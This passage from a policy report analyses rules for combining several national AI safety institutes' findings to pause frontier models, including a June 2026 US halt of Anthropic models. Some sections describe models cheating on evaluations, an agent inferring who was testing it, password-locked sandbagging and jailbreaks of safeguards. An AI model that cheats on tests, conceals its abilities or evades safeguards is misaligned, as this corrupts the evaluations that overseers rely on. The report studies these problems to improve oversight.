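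The single-credible-finding rule has no row because its rates depend on the quality test. Suppose the test passes 90% of correct adverse findings and 30% of mistaken ones. Each institute then triggers a pause with probability 0.63 for a model that has crossed the threshold and 0.03 for one that has not. Under the rule, the overall probabilities of a pause are 0.949 and 0.087, which would mean 5 misses and 79 false alarms per 1,000 models. These pass rates are invented, like the other inputs, but they show how much this kind of rule could gain from a test that separates good findings from bad ones.

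### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Choosing between the rules requires a view on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost *C*, and count correct decisions as free. For a rule with detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*, the expected cost per model is

$$0.9F + 0.1\,C\,(1 - D)$$

This gives an expected loss of 0.2439 + 0.0027*C* for the strictest-finding rule, 0.0252 + 0.0216*C* for the majority rule, 0.09 + 0.03*C* for the home-country rule and 0.0009 + 0.0657*C* for unanimity. Of these four, unanimity has the lowest expected loss when *C* is below about 0.55, the majority rule when *C* is between about 0.55 and 11.6, and the strictest-finding rule when *C* is above about 11.6. The home-country rule never has the lowest. With the invented quality test, the single-credible-finding rule would have a lower expected loss than any of them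 for *C* between about 3.2 and 70.

A government that has agreed to pause models at all presumably thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm, so *C* is above 1 and unanimity is hard to defend. How far *C* should be above 1 is a political judgement about the harm a dangerous model could do and the harm of holding back a safe one. It also depends on the length of the pause, because a mistaken pause of two weeks does less harm than one of a year.

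The formula leaves out the cost of testing, which is central to Sah and Stiglitz's analysis. The home-country rule needs one institute's tests, while the majority rule may need three. At *C* = 10, the majority rule lowers the average cost of errors per model by about 0.15 times the cost of a false alarm compared with the home-country rule, so two extra sets of tests are worthwhile if each costs less than about 7% of a false alarm. Under the strictest-finding rule, institutes could run fewer tests by testing in turn and stopping at the first adverse finding. In this example they would run 2.6 sets of tests on average instead of 3, but most models would wait longer for a decision.

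### What a particular split implies

The same inputs show how likely it is that a model has crossed, given the findings actually on the table. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The prior odds here are 0.1 to 0.9, or 1/9. An adverse finding is seven times as likely for a crossed model as for an uncrossed one (0.7 against 0.1), so it multiplies the odds by 7. A clearing finding is a third as likely (0.3 against 0.9), so it divides them by 3. With *a* adverse and *b* clearing findings,

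$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{9} \times 7^a \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^b$$

If the probability of a crossing is *P*, the expected loss is *PC* from releasing the model and 1 − *P* from pausing it. Pausing has the lower expected loss when *PC* is larger than 1 − *P*, or equivalently when the odds of a crossing multiplied by *C* exceed 1.

| Adverse findings out of three | Probability that the model has crossed | Pause if *C* is above |
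|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 243 |
| 1 | 8% | 11.6 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.03 |

One adverse finding and two clearing ones put the probability that the model has crossed the threshold slightly below the initial 10%. The model has probably not crossed, but a government can still have good reason to pause, provided that a miss would be at least twelve times as bad as a false alarm.

If the other two institutes have had no access to the model, however, the same adverse finding raises the probability to 44%. The majority rule as defined earlier treats the two cases alike, because it counts an institute that hasn't tested the model as having made no adverse finding. To reflect the evidence, the rule would have to distinguish institutes that cleared the model from those that never tested it. The same calculation would give more weight to institutes with better records.

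*C* and the prior odds affect the decision only through their product, so the prior matters as much as *C*. If one model in a hundred had crossed the threshold, a single adverse finding would justify a pause only for *C* above about 127, whereas if half had, *C* would only need to be above about 1.3. The successor to a model that has already crossed a threshold has a high prior, so a single adverse finding about it warrants a quicker response than the same finding about a much weaker model.

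Sah and Stiglitz found a similar dependence in their analysis of committees. The worse the projects a committee considers, the more votes it should require to approve one. They proved that a simple majority is best when members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one and an unscreened project is worth nothing on average. In other cases, the best number of votes can be higher or lower.

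The best rule also depends on the number of institutes. With ten institutes that have the same error rates as these three, the strictest-finding rule would raise a false alarm for 65% of models that have not crossed the threshold. For any *C* between about 2.7 and 57, the rule with the lowest expected loss would be to pause on four adverse findings, two short of a majority.

### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

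The best-known argument for majority voting is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group that decides between two alternatives, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the members are right or wrong independently. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows through odd sizes, and approaches 1.

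In the three-institute example, a single institute is right for 88% of models and the majority for 95%. But being right most often is a poor goal when crossings are rare. A rule that never paused any model would be right for 90% of them. The strictest-finding rule is right for only 75%, yet it does the least harm overall of the four rules when misses are very harmful.

Average accuracy can also be high when institutes fail to detect most dangerous models. Suppose weak elicitation cut each institute's detection rate to 0.4 and left its false-alarm rate at 0.1. Each institute would still classify about 85% of models correctly. But with three institutes, majority rule would detect only 35% of the models that had crossed the threshold, fewer than any institute alone, while the strictest-finding rule would detect 78%. A later version of the theorem therefore requires members to be right more than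 half the time on crossed models and on uncrossed models separately. If institutes miss more than half of the crossed models, adding more institutes makes a majority worse at catching them.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Institutes that never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if their votes have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence and shared methods among such causes. In a version of the theorem that allows for common causes, larger groups are still more likely to be right, but their accuracy does not approach 100%, because misleading shared evidence will mislead a large majority.

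### When the institutes err together

Suppose that half the time all three institutes give the same answer, with the error rates of a single institute, and the rest of the time they err independently. Each rule's error rates are then halfway between those of a single institute and those the rule would have if the institutes always erred independently.

| Rule | Detection, independent | Detection, half shared | False alarms, independent | False alarms, half shared |
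|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest finding | 0.973 | 0.837 | 0.271 | 0.186 |
| Majority | 0.784 | 0.742 | 0.028 | 0.064 |
| Home country | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The strictest-finding rule loses much of its main advantage, since its misses rise from 3 to 16 per 1,000 models. The majority rule's false alarms more than double. Yet the strictest-finding rule still becomes preferable to the majority rule at the same value of *C*, 11.6. When the institutes all agree, every rule gives the same result, so only the independent half of the cases affects the comparison. The better rule for any given *C* is therefore the same as before, but choosing it makes only half as much difference.

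Agreement becomes much weaker evidence. Three adverse findings now mean a 53% chance that the model has crossed, down from 97%. Two adverse findings and one clearing finding mean a higher chance, 64%, because a split is possible only if the institutes were not all repeating one answer. Three clearing findings leave a 2.2% chance of a crossing, five times the earlier figure. A government that relies on unanimous clearance should therefore check how much the institutes' testing methods differed.

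How the institutes share errors matters as well as how often. In the example above, any two institutes' findings have a correlation of 0.5. But Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, points out that many patterns of voting can produce the same correlations between pairs. He gives a formula for the case in which there is no further dependence among three or more voters at once. For three voters who are each right with probability *p* and have a pairwise correlation of *c*, it reduces to

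$$M(p,c) = M(p,0) - 6c\,(p - 0.5)\,p\,(1-p)$$

where *M* is the chance that the majority is right. With *c* at 0.5, the majority's detection rate falls to 0.658 and its false-alarm rate rises to 0.136, so it does worse than one institute on both counts. The reason is that errors now tend to come in pairs, and two mistaken institutes outvote the one that is right. A lone adverse finding would mean a 64% chance of a crossing, and two against one only 8%, the reverse of the independent case. The strictest-finding rule would be cheaper than the majority rule for any *C* above about 0.55.

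That case is close to the strongest correlation the formula allows, but something like it could happen if two institutes shared a faulty tool and the third had built its own. According to Kaniovski, Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation between voters stays below a ceiling. This ceiling is lower for larger groups. Nobody has measured the correlation between national institutes, so it is unclear whether it is below the ceiling.

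### Where shared errors come from

Common software is one likely source of shared errors. In 2024 UK AISI publicly released its testing toolkit, Inspect, along with a collection of ready-made tests that has grown to more than 200. In June 2026 AISI reported that other government institutions had adopted the toolkit, and that METR and another testing organisation, Apollo Research, build their evaluations on it. Wide use means more people look for bugs, and Inspect has had over 240 contributors. But, as in joint testing, a bug they all overlook could bias several countries' findings in the same direction.

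Models that cheat can cause shared false alarms. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used an automated monitor to look for actions that broke the rules of the institute's hacking tests or went outside their scope. Every model attempted some, such as searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for answers. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published results. It does not expect cheating to remain easy to catch, because more capable models may hide their methods better. Asking the models does not solve the problem, since they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

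*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that at least 4.8% of the American institute's old logs on one internal benchmark contained a solution obtained by cheating. Models had crashed the target server with a flood of traffic or similar attack instead of exploiting the flaw under test. On three other measures, the rate was between 0.1% and 0.3%. A rate of 4.8% can matter a great deal if one success is enough for an adverse finding. If each of ten attempts independently had a 4.8% chance of successful cheating, an institute that missed the cheating would record at least one false success 39% of the time. A second institute with the same loophole in its tests would run the same risk.

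A model that recognises a test can cause several institutes to miss the same crossing. In April 2026 AISI described running an AI agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed-off environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. A model can recognise a tester without holding back, but one that did both might do so with every institute. If one crossed model in five hid its ability from everyone, none of the rules could detect more than 80% of crossed models, however many institutes took part. With three institutes, the strictest-finding rule would detect 78%.

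### Measuring the real rates

To learn its error rates, an institute needs to test models whose true abilities someone else already knows. Those abilities are rarely known for real frontier models. If a model is paused, there is little chance to find out that it was harmless. If it is released, its dangerous abilities may become apparent only when someone finds a better way to elicit them. Few models have reached the highest thresholds.

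One solution is to build test cases. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did this for sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. A "red team" prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, though the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers. A "blue team" then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without retraining the models. It caught one of the two and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

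In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. One such answer was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance, but training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. These results cannot replace the 0.7 and 0.1 in the example, because the red team designed its models to defeat the testers, and the testers were judging whether a model was hiding something, not whether it had crossed a threshold. The sample is also too small. One detection in two is compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues say that they cannot estimate detection rates from so few models and a single team of testers.

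A usable estimate would take a much larger exercise. To measure a detection rate near 0.7 to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, an institute would need about 80 models that had crossed the threshold. To measure a false-alarm rate near 0.1 to within five points, it would need about 140 models that had not crossed it. If every institute tested the same models without knowing which had crossed the threshold, governments would also learn how often the institutes made the same mistakes, which they could not learn from separate exercises.

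Three institutes' ordinary findings give some information about their error rates, even when nobody knows which models have actually crossed the threshold. Each model receives one of eight possible patterns of adverse and clearing findings. Over many models, the frequencies of these patterns are enough, in principle, to calculate each institute's two error rates and the share of models that have crossed. The method assumes that the institutes' errors are independent, so it would underestimate their error rates if they tended to miss the same things.

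A single detection rate is a simplification. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats the rate as a function of how dangerous a model is. An institute might detect nearly every model far above a threshold but only half of those just past it. Planted models would therefore have to include many borderline cases, where national findings are most likely to conflict. Institutes would also have to repeat the exercise as models improve, because a rate measured on one generation may be too high for a later one that is better at recognising tests.

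## Rules under which one adverse finding is enough

The strictest-finding rule and the single-credible-finding rule both allow one institute to stop a model that all the others have cleared. That makes sense only if an adverse finding deserves more trust than a clearing one. It often does, because a single success shows that the model can do the task, whereas a failure may be due to poor testing.

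### One success against several failures

An institute that sees a model break into a hardened system knows the model can do it, but a failed attempt shows only that the model failed with those prompts, tools and budget. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, says it is widely accepted that tests set a lower bound on ability but not an upper one. He also proves that no test of behaviour can distinguish a weak model from a strong one that imitates it exactly. Tests probably miss abilities more often for simpler reasons. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites Apollo Research's observation that models that fail without tools often succeed when given them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes how people discovered only after a system's release that it gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in an unusual code.

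Suppose country B gets a model to complete an attack, and countries A and C do not. A majority rule would let the two failures outweigh the success, which is a mistake if B's success is genuine.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies how much more evidence a success provides than a failure. Let ε be the chance that a testing procedure reports an ability in a model that lacks it. A reproduced success then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/ε, or 100 if ε is 1%. If models that have the ability rarely display it, a failure barely changes the odds.

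The argument for the strictest-finding rule depends mostly on how rarely an adverse finding is wrong. The three institutes in the earlier calculation had a 70% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. With those rates, one adverse finding against two clearing ones meant an 8% chance that the model had crossed the threshold. If each institute's false-alarm rate were 1% instead, the same split would mean a 42% chance. The strictest-finding rule would then have a lower expected loss than the majority rule whenever a miss was more than 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 11.6 times before.

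Whether one adverse finding is enough also depends on how the threshold is defined. One success shows that a model can do something at all, but a threshold for reliability requires a success rate, and failures are evidence about that rate. Kaur considers a model tested with 520 harmful prompts and compares the hypotheses that it complies with 1% or 0.5% of them. If it never complies, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. A single harmful answer also favours the lower rate, though less strongly, since a model with the higher rate would be expected to give about five. A clean result does little to rule out a compliance rate of one in a thousand or lower.

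Clearing findings can also be stronger evidence than the asymmetry suggests when the testers are good. In another of Kaur's examples, a team would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so its failure divides the odds of danger by nine. The strictest-finding rule discards this evidence. As Mahran points out, though, the evidence is sound only if the model is not hiding its ability.

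### Invalid demonstrations

A success proves an ability only if the model really succeeded, and the scoring can be wrong. Mahran cites work in which a benchmark score changed when researchers replaced the judge but kept the model's answers the same. An institute with a lenient judge could report that a model had crossed a threshold when the transcripts don't show that it did.

Leaked answers are harder to spot because the transcript looks like competent work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists contaminated data and narrow testing among the reasons that tests can overstate practical performance. OpenAI had this concern about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, so before reaching a judgement it built new tasks from recent vulnerabilities, which an institute short of time might not do.

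The British and American institutes have both found cases in their logs of models cheating on evaluations. A single undetected cheat can lead an institute to a mistaken adverse finding, which is enough under these rules to count the threshold as crossed.

The argument fits biology less well than cyber. A tester can run an attack on a browser to see whether it works, but would not build a biological weapon to check a finding. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, comprehensive studies of how AI affects weapons development are rare, expensive, and limited by law and ethics. Evaluations also tend to assess one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several. It is unclear, according to the report, whether evaluations under- or overestimate the risk. An adverse finding on biological weapons is therefore an estimate from proxies, so there is less reason to let it override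 two other estimates.

The strictest-finding rule has no quality test. An institute's adverse finding binds everyone until that institute withdraws it, even if the finding rests on a scoring bug.

### How the threshold drifts down

Many findings rest on scores, which contain errors. Suppose several equally accurate institutes measure the same model, and each reading is the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error. The average of their readings will be about right, but the strictest-finding rule uses the highest reading, which will usually be too high.

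With two institutes, the higher reading is the average of the two plus half the gap between them, so the excess is half the average gap. The gap has a standard deviation of √2σ, so its average size is 2σ/√π and the excess is σ/√π, or 0.56σ. For larger groups, the excess comes from numerical tables. The example below uses a stated threshold score of 80 and a σ of 3 points. The "real threshold" is the true ability at which the highest reading averages 80.

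| Institutes | Average excess of the highest reading | Real threshold | Chance of pausing a model whose true score is 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 78.3 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 77.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 76.5 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 75.4 | 82% |

Each new member lowers the threshold that applies in practice, without a vote to change it. A government that joins ten others under this rule has agreed to a noticeably stricter threshold than the one in the text it signed.

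When a model's true score is below the threshold, the least accurate institute has the most influence on whether the model is paused. Adding an inaccurate institute therefore raises the chance of a pause more than adding an accurate one. For example, three institutes with errors of 3 points would have a 7% chance of pausing a model whose true score is 74. If one of them had errors of 9 points instead, the chance would rise to 29%, and nearly all of the increase would come from that institute.

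Drafters can correct for this by raising the trigger. With three institutes they would add 0.85σ, so that a pause requires a reading of about 82.5. The rule would then pause a model with a true score of 83 about 92% of the time, and one with a true score of 77 about 9% of the time. A single institute using the original trigger would pause them 84% and 16% of the time, so the corrected rule makes both kinds of error less often. Drafters would need to know σ and to recalculate the trigger whenever an institute joined. The correction also doesn't work for findings reported only as yes or no.

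All of this assumes that readings are as likely to be too high as too low, but weak elicitation makes them too low. If institutes typically underestimate a model by 0.85σ, the highest of three readings is right on average and the uncorrected rule needs no correction. The first joint tests by the American, British and Singaporean institutes provide some evidence of underestimation. The highest SQuAD score came from the team that had worked hardest on its prompts, and the lowest GSM8K score came from a fault, so the highest reading was probably the best one in both cases. However, two benchmarks are limited evidence, and the cheating that institutes have found since then raises scores.

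The drift is smaller when institutes share errors, because their estimates are less spread out. If the errors of any two institutes have a correlation of 0.5, the excess with three institutes falls from 0.85σ to 0.60σ. No rule for combining findings removes the shared part of the error.

### The unilateralist's curse

The same arithmetic applies when institutes have identical scores but judge them differently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead. The country that acts is the one with the most favourable estimate, and the most favourable of twenty estimates is probably too favourable. Although no country is selfish or biased, the group acts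 too often because any one member can act for all of them.

A power to stop an action works the same way in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect an honest and unusually pessimistic view of what the resolution would do. Under the strictest-finding rule, every institute can veto a model's release. If all the institutes used OpenAI's threshold, the one with the loosest reading of "many" hardened systems would set the word's meaning for everyone.

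One remedy is for institutes to share their data and reasoning before they report. Another is for each institute to ask whether it would still believe its adverse finding if all the others had cleared the model, since only then does its finding change the outcome under this rule. In the earlier example it might well not, because two clearing findings cut the chance of a crossing from 44% to 8%. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) makes the same point about projects that many actors could block, where each actor should raise its estimate of the project's benefit.

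Bostrom and colleagues calculate the adjustment for a case where the true values of projects and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. Each actor should go ahead only if it estimates the value above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four. The signs flip for a veto, so one of four institutes should block a release only if it judges the release harmful by more than one standard deviation.

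This adjustment should be written into the rule, as a higher trigger or a quality test, rather than made privately by each institute. Other governments read a finding as a report of what the institute saw, and they would not know how much the institute had discounted it. If several institutes discounted their results on the assumption that the others had cleared the model, they could all clear a model that each thought dangerous. Letting a majority or one designated member decide also removes the bias, and Bostrom and colleagues found that a majority vote performed well in their theoretical model.

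Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone acting against the views of their peers, which is awkward for their argument. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. An institute that alone reports a danger has something in common with him. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this concession its main point. Bostrom and colleagues answer the historical objection by arguing that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess of unilateral action did them good.

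If pressure from companies and allies makes institutes reluctant to report danger, a rule biased towards pausing may bring decisions closer to the right level. The unilateralist's curse also applies to release. When several developers could each release a model with a given ability, the one most optimistic about the risk is likely to release first. Armstrong thinks the curse is worst for rare disasters, lightly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three descriptions. Letting any one institute block a release counters this bias with a bias towards pausing, but there is no reason to expect the two to be the same size.

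A mistaken pause is usually easier to undo than a mistaken release, at least once a developer has published a model's weights. That favours accepting some mistaken pauses, but only if somebody can end them. A rule that let one institute prolong a pause indefinitely would lose this advantage.

### What "credible" could require

Under the single-credible-finding rule, one good demonstration is enough to establish that a model has crossed the threshold, and the credibility requirement is meant to screen out bad ones. How well the rule works depends on how credibility is defined. Four requirements come up repeatedly in proposals and disputes, and they catch different errors.

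| Requirement | What it can expose | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Records open to inspection | Scoring errors, cheating, an odd set-up | Answers the model remembered from training |
| Independent rerun | Luck, faults in one institute's software | Faults that both teams share |
| Comparison with existing tools | Abilities that attackers already have | A gradual rise across many models |
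| Severity grade | Real but minor abilities | Disagreement about the scale |

Records have to include how the tester elicited the ability. According to *Frontier Lag*, a claim about what a model can do is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" without that information. For dangerous abilities, the records would have to be open only to the other institutes, since a full record of a successful attack is itself a hazard.

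The rule needs to specify how the rerun is done. If the second institute tests from scratch, with the same 70% detection rate as before, it will fail to confirm three in ten correct findings. The rule would then require two institutes to detect the ability independently, which is the same as the majority rule when there are three institutes. If the second institute instead works from the first team's records, it only has to check whether following the same steps reproduces the reported success, which it can do even if its own elicitation is weaker. To catch leaked answers as well, it would need to apply the method to fresh tasks.

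Comparison with existing tools is the most contentious requirement. If attackers can already do something with models on the market, pausing another model because it can do the same achieves little. But if each new model is compared only with the last one, small increases can add up to a large one without any model failing the test. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a named year, prevents this, and the developers' thresholds for biology already use one.

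There are two recent proposals for severity scales, both written for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out a scale the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes one for the US government.

| Question | Anthropic's criterion | CNAS's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
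| For how many tasks does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | None |
| Does it survive long, agentic tasks? | None | Depth |
| How easily can others obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

The first three questions also apply to findings about ability. The last does not, because anyone with access to a released model can use its abilities. Neither proposal sets a grade at which a model should be withdrawn from the market. CNAS would have the government match its response to the assessment, from requiring a patch to cutting off public access. It also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process that reproduces each report and tests it on other models. US agencies would then be judging whether reports are credible, and other governments would have to decide whether to accept the results.

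### EC–Hormones and the minority view

Adjudicators at the World Trade Organization have had to decide when one dissenting scientific opinion is enough to justify restricting imports. Under the organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a member may restrict imports to protect health only if it bases the measure on a risk assessment. The European Communities banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban.

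The WTO's Appellate Body came close to a rule that one credible finding is enough in its 1998 *EC–Hormones* report. It held that a risk assessment need not reflect the view of most scientists, and that a responsible government may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources", especially when the risk is life-threatening and appears imminent.

The European Communities still lost on this point. Their general studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but did not address residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert, Dr Lucier, had estimated that one in every million women would get breast cancer from eating such meat. The Appellate Body noted that, if he was right, up to 371 people in the European Union could be affected, but it found his opinion insufficient because it did not come from his own studies of those residues, and the studies that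 did address them had reached the opposite conclusion. For another hormone, MGA, the Communities relied on research into related substances, and the Appellate Body held that there was no risk assessment at all.

The equivalent for AI would be to require a finding about the specific model and threshold. An institute could not rely on the general dangers of frontier models or on tests of the model's predecessor, though the predecessor's results are good reason to test the new model quickly.

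Ten years later, in another dispute over the same ban, the WTO's Appellate Body turned the idea into a series of steps. A reviewer should identify the scientific basis of the measure and check that it comes from a qualified and respected source. The work must be rigorous enough to count as legitimate science, but most scientists need not agree with it. The reasoning must be coherent, the evidence must support the conclusions, and the results must be enough to warrant the measure. The reviewer may not redo the assessment or decide by counting experts, and the Appellate Body criticised the lower panel for doing something close to that.

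When the evidence is too limited for a full assessment, the agreement applies a lower standard and allows provisional measures. According to the trade-law comment *2 quick points on Hormones II* (2008), the support of one qualified and respected scientific source can be enough to show that there are gaps in the evidence. Governments could make the same distinction for AI. A well-documented adverse finding might justify a provisional pause with a fixed end date while others check it. A longer pause would need a finding that had passed that check.

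The WTO analogy is limited because the WTO was deciding whether a government could restrict imports into its own market. Under the single-credible-finding rule, one institute's finding stops the model in every participating country, including those whose institutes disagree. It seems reasonable to set a stricter test for a finding that binds others than for one that binds only the government relying on it.

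### Who judges credibility

Someone has to decide whether a finding is credible enough to count, and that reviewer may end up with more power than any institute. In the three-institute example, if B alone reports an adverse finding, the reviewer's decision determines the outcome. If the developer's home government appoints the reviewer, the rule works much like the home-country rule whenever a foreign institute objects. If the institutes vote on credibility instead, A and C can reject B's finding, which brings back the majority rule.

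The hormones litigation suggests this is a practical worry. The 2008 panel and the Appellate Body considered the same European risk assessment but disagreed about how a reviewer should read it. The panel asked what most of its experts thought, or whose opinion was best argued. The Appellate Body thought it should have asked whether the European position had respectable support, a question that can easily have a different answer. *Of Apples and Oranges and Hormones in Beef* argues that the WTO's case law never gave a strong rationale for its standard of review, and that the standard should vary with the kind of risk.

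Narrow questions reduce the reviewer's discretion without removing it. Politics has much less room to influence the answer to "Did a second team reproduce the result from the records?" than to "Is the finding serious enough?" Drafters could fix the severity scale and the baseline in advance, and confine the reviewer to checking whether the finding meets them. They would also have to say whether a finding lapses or stands if the reviewer misses its deadline, since the reviewer could bring about that outcome by doing nothing.

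### The June 2026 halt

The closest thing to a real case is the American order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government acted on a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and no institute had published a finding that the model had crossed a threshold, so the order did not apply either rule. But a report from one source stopped a frontier model worldwide, and the argument that followed was largely about whether the report was good enough.

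Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal account that the order resulted from concerns Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised with the White House. CNAS reports that officials had heard of similar results from several other companies and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the weakness and withdraw the model.

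The letter that reached Anthropic on 12 June gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

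Anthropic disputed the finding at once. It later reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in handling software vulnerabilities who believed she was the only outside expert to have read the research, argues in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the model had done ordinary defensive work and that removing the ability would make it worse at defence. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter against the order. Senator Mark Warner accepted that export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be justified, but objected that this one was imposed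 without a transparent process.

The government's side is harder to assess. Officials called their source a "highly credible trusted partner", but in late June CNAS still considered the severity contested. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted soon after the order that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. The cause of the order is also uncertain, and Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two rival explanations. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company, and the other is that the order continued an older quarrel with the Pentagon.

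The critics' evidence has weaknesses too. Anthropic gave Moussouris the research, which she said the colleagues who signed the letter had not read. Anthropic itself made the comparison with other models. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is the developer's account of the institute's opinion.

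With those reservations, the case is a useful trial of the four requirements. The records were closed, but a rerun would have confirmed the report, because Anthropic itself found that the technique worked. A credibility test that required only reproduction would therefore have allowed the halt. If Anthropic's tests are right, the report fails the other two requirements, because the model gave attackers nothing that weaker models did not and the bypass was narrow.

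Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new deployments. The warning is self-interested but hard to fault. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. It found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours, according to CNAS's description of Anthropic's documentation, although Anthropic denied that any tester had found a universal one. If any bypass counts as an adverse finding, every model will have one, and the strictest-finding rule becomes a ban on new models.

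The Commerce Department eased the controls in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that safeguards were now sufficient for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. Chatham House pointed out that all the organisations were American. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

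### What a mistaken halt costs

The June halt cannot be classed as either a false alarm or a correct one in this report's sense, because there was no threshold for the model to cross. It still imposed the kinds of costs that a false alarm would, though nobody appears to have published a total.

Customers lost access to a model they had begun to use, though Anthropic's other models stayed available. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, the research firm Gartner called the block the first by a government on a model customers were already using, and warned businesses to treat such interventions as an operational risk.

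Cyber defenders lost more. Several allied governments had been using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in critical systems, and the EU lost access days after Anthropic had offered it. A model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, so a mistaken pause keeps defenders from fixing some flaws. A false alarm in cybersecurity therefore does more harm than the lost sales alone, which lowers the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm. Moussouris expected foreign and open-weight models to match most of the abilities within months, in which case attackers would have lost little.

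A mistaken pause still affects users after it ends if the government lifts it in return for tighter safeguards. To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

Foreign governments also drew conclusions about relying on American models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially those with downloadable weights, would be an attractive back-up for some uses. If mistaken pauses push users towards models nobody can recall, a later, correct pause will achieve less. Leicht doubted that this would worry Washington much, given America's lead in chips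 and data centres.

The order may also have interfered with testing. It covered foreign nationals without exception, and Chatham House warned that such restrictions shut out non-American safety institutes and weaken the shared evidence. When one institute's finding triggers a pause, other institutes need to check that finding, so the pause should exempt them from the start.

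## Letting a majority of institutes decide

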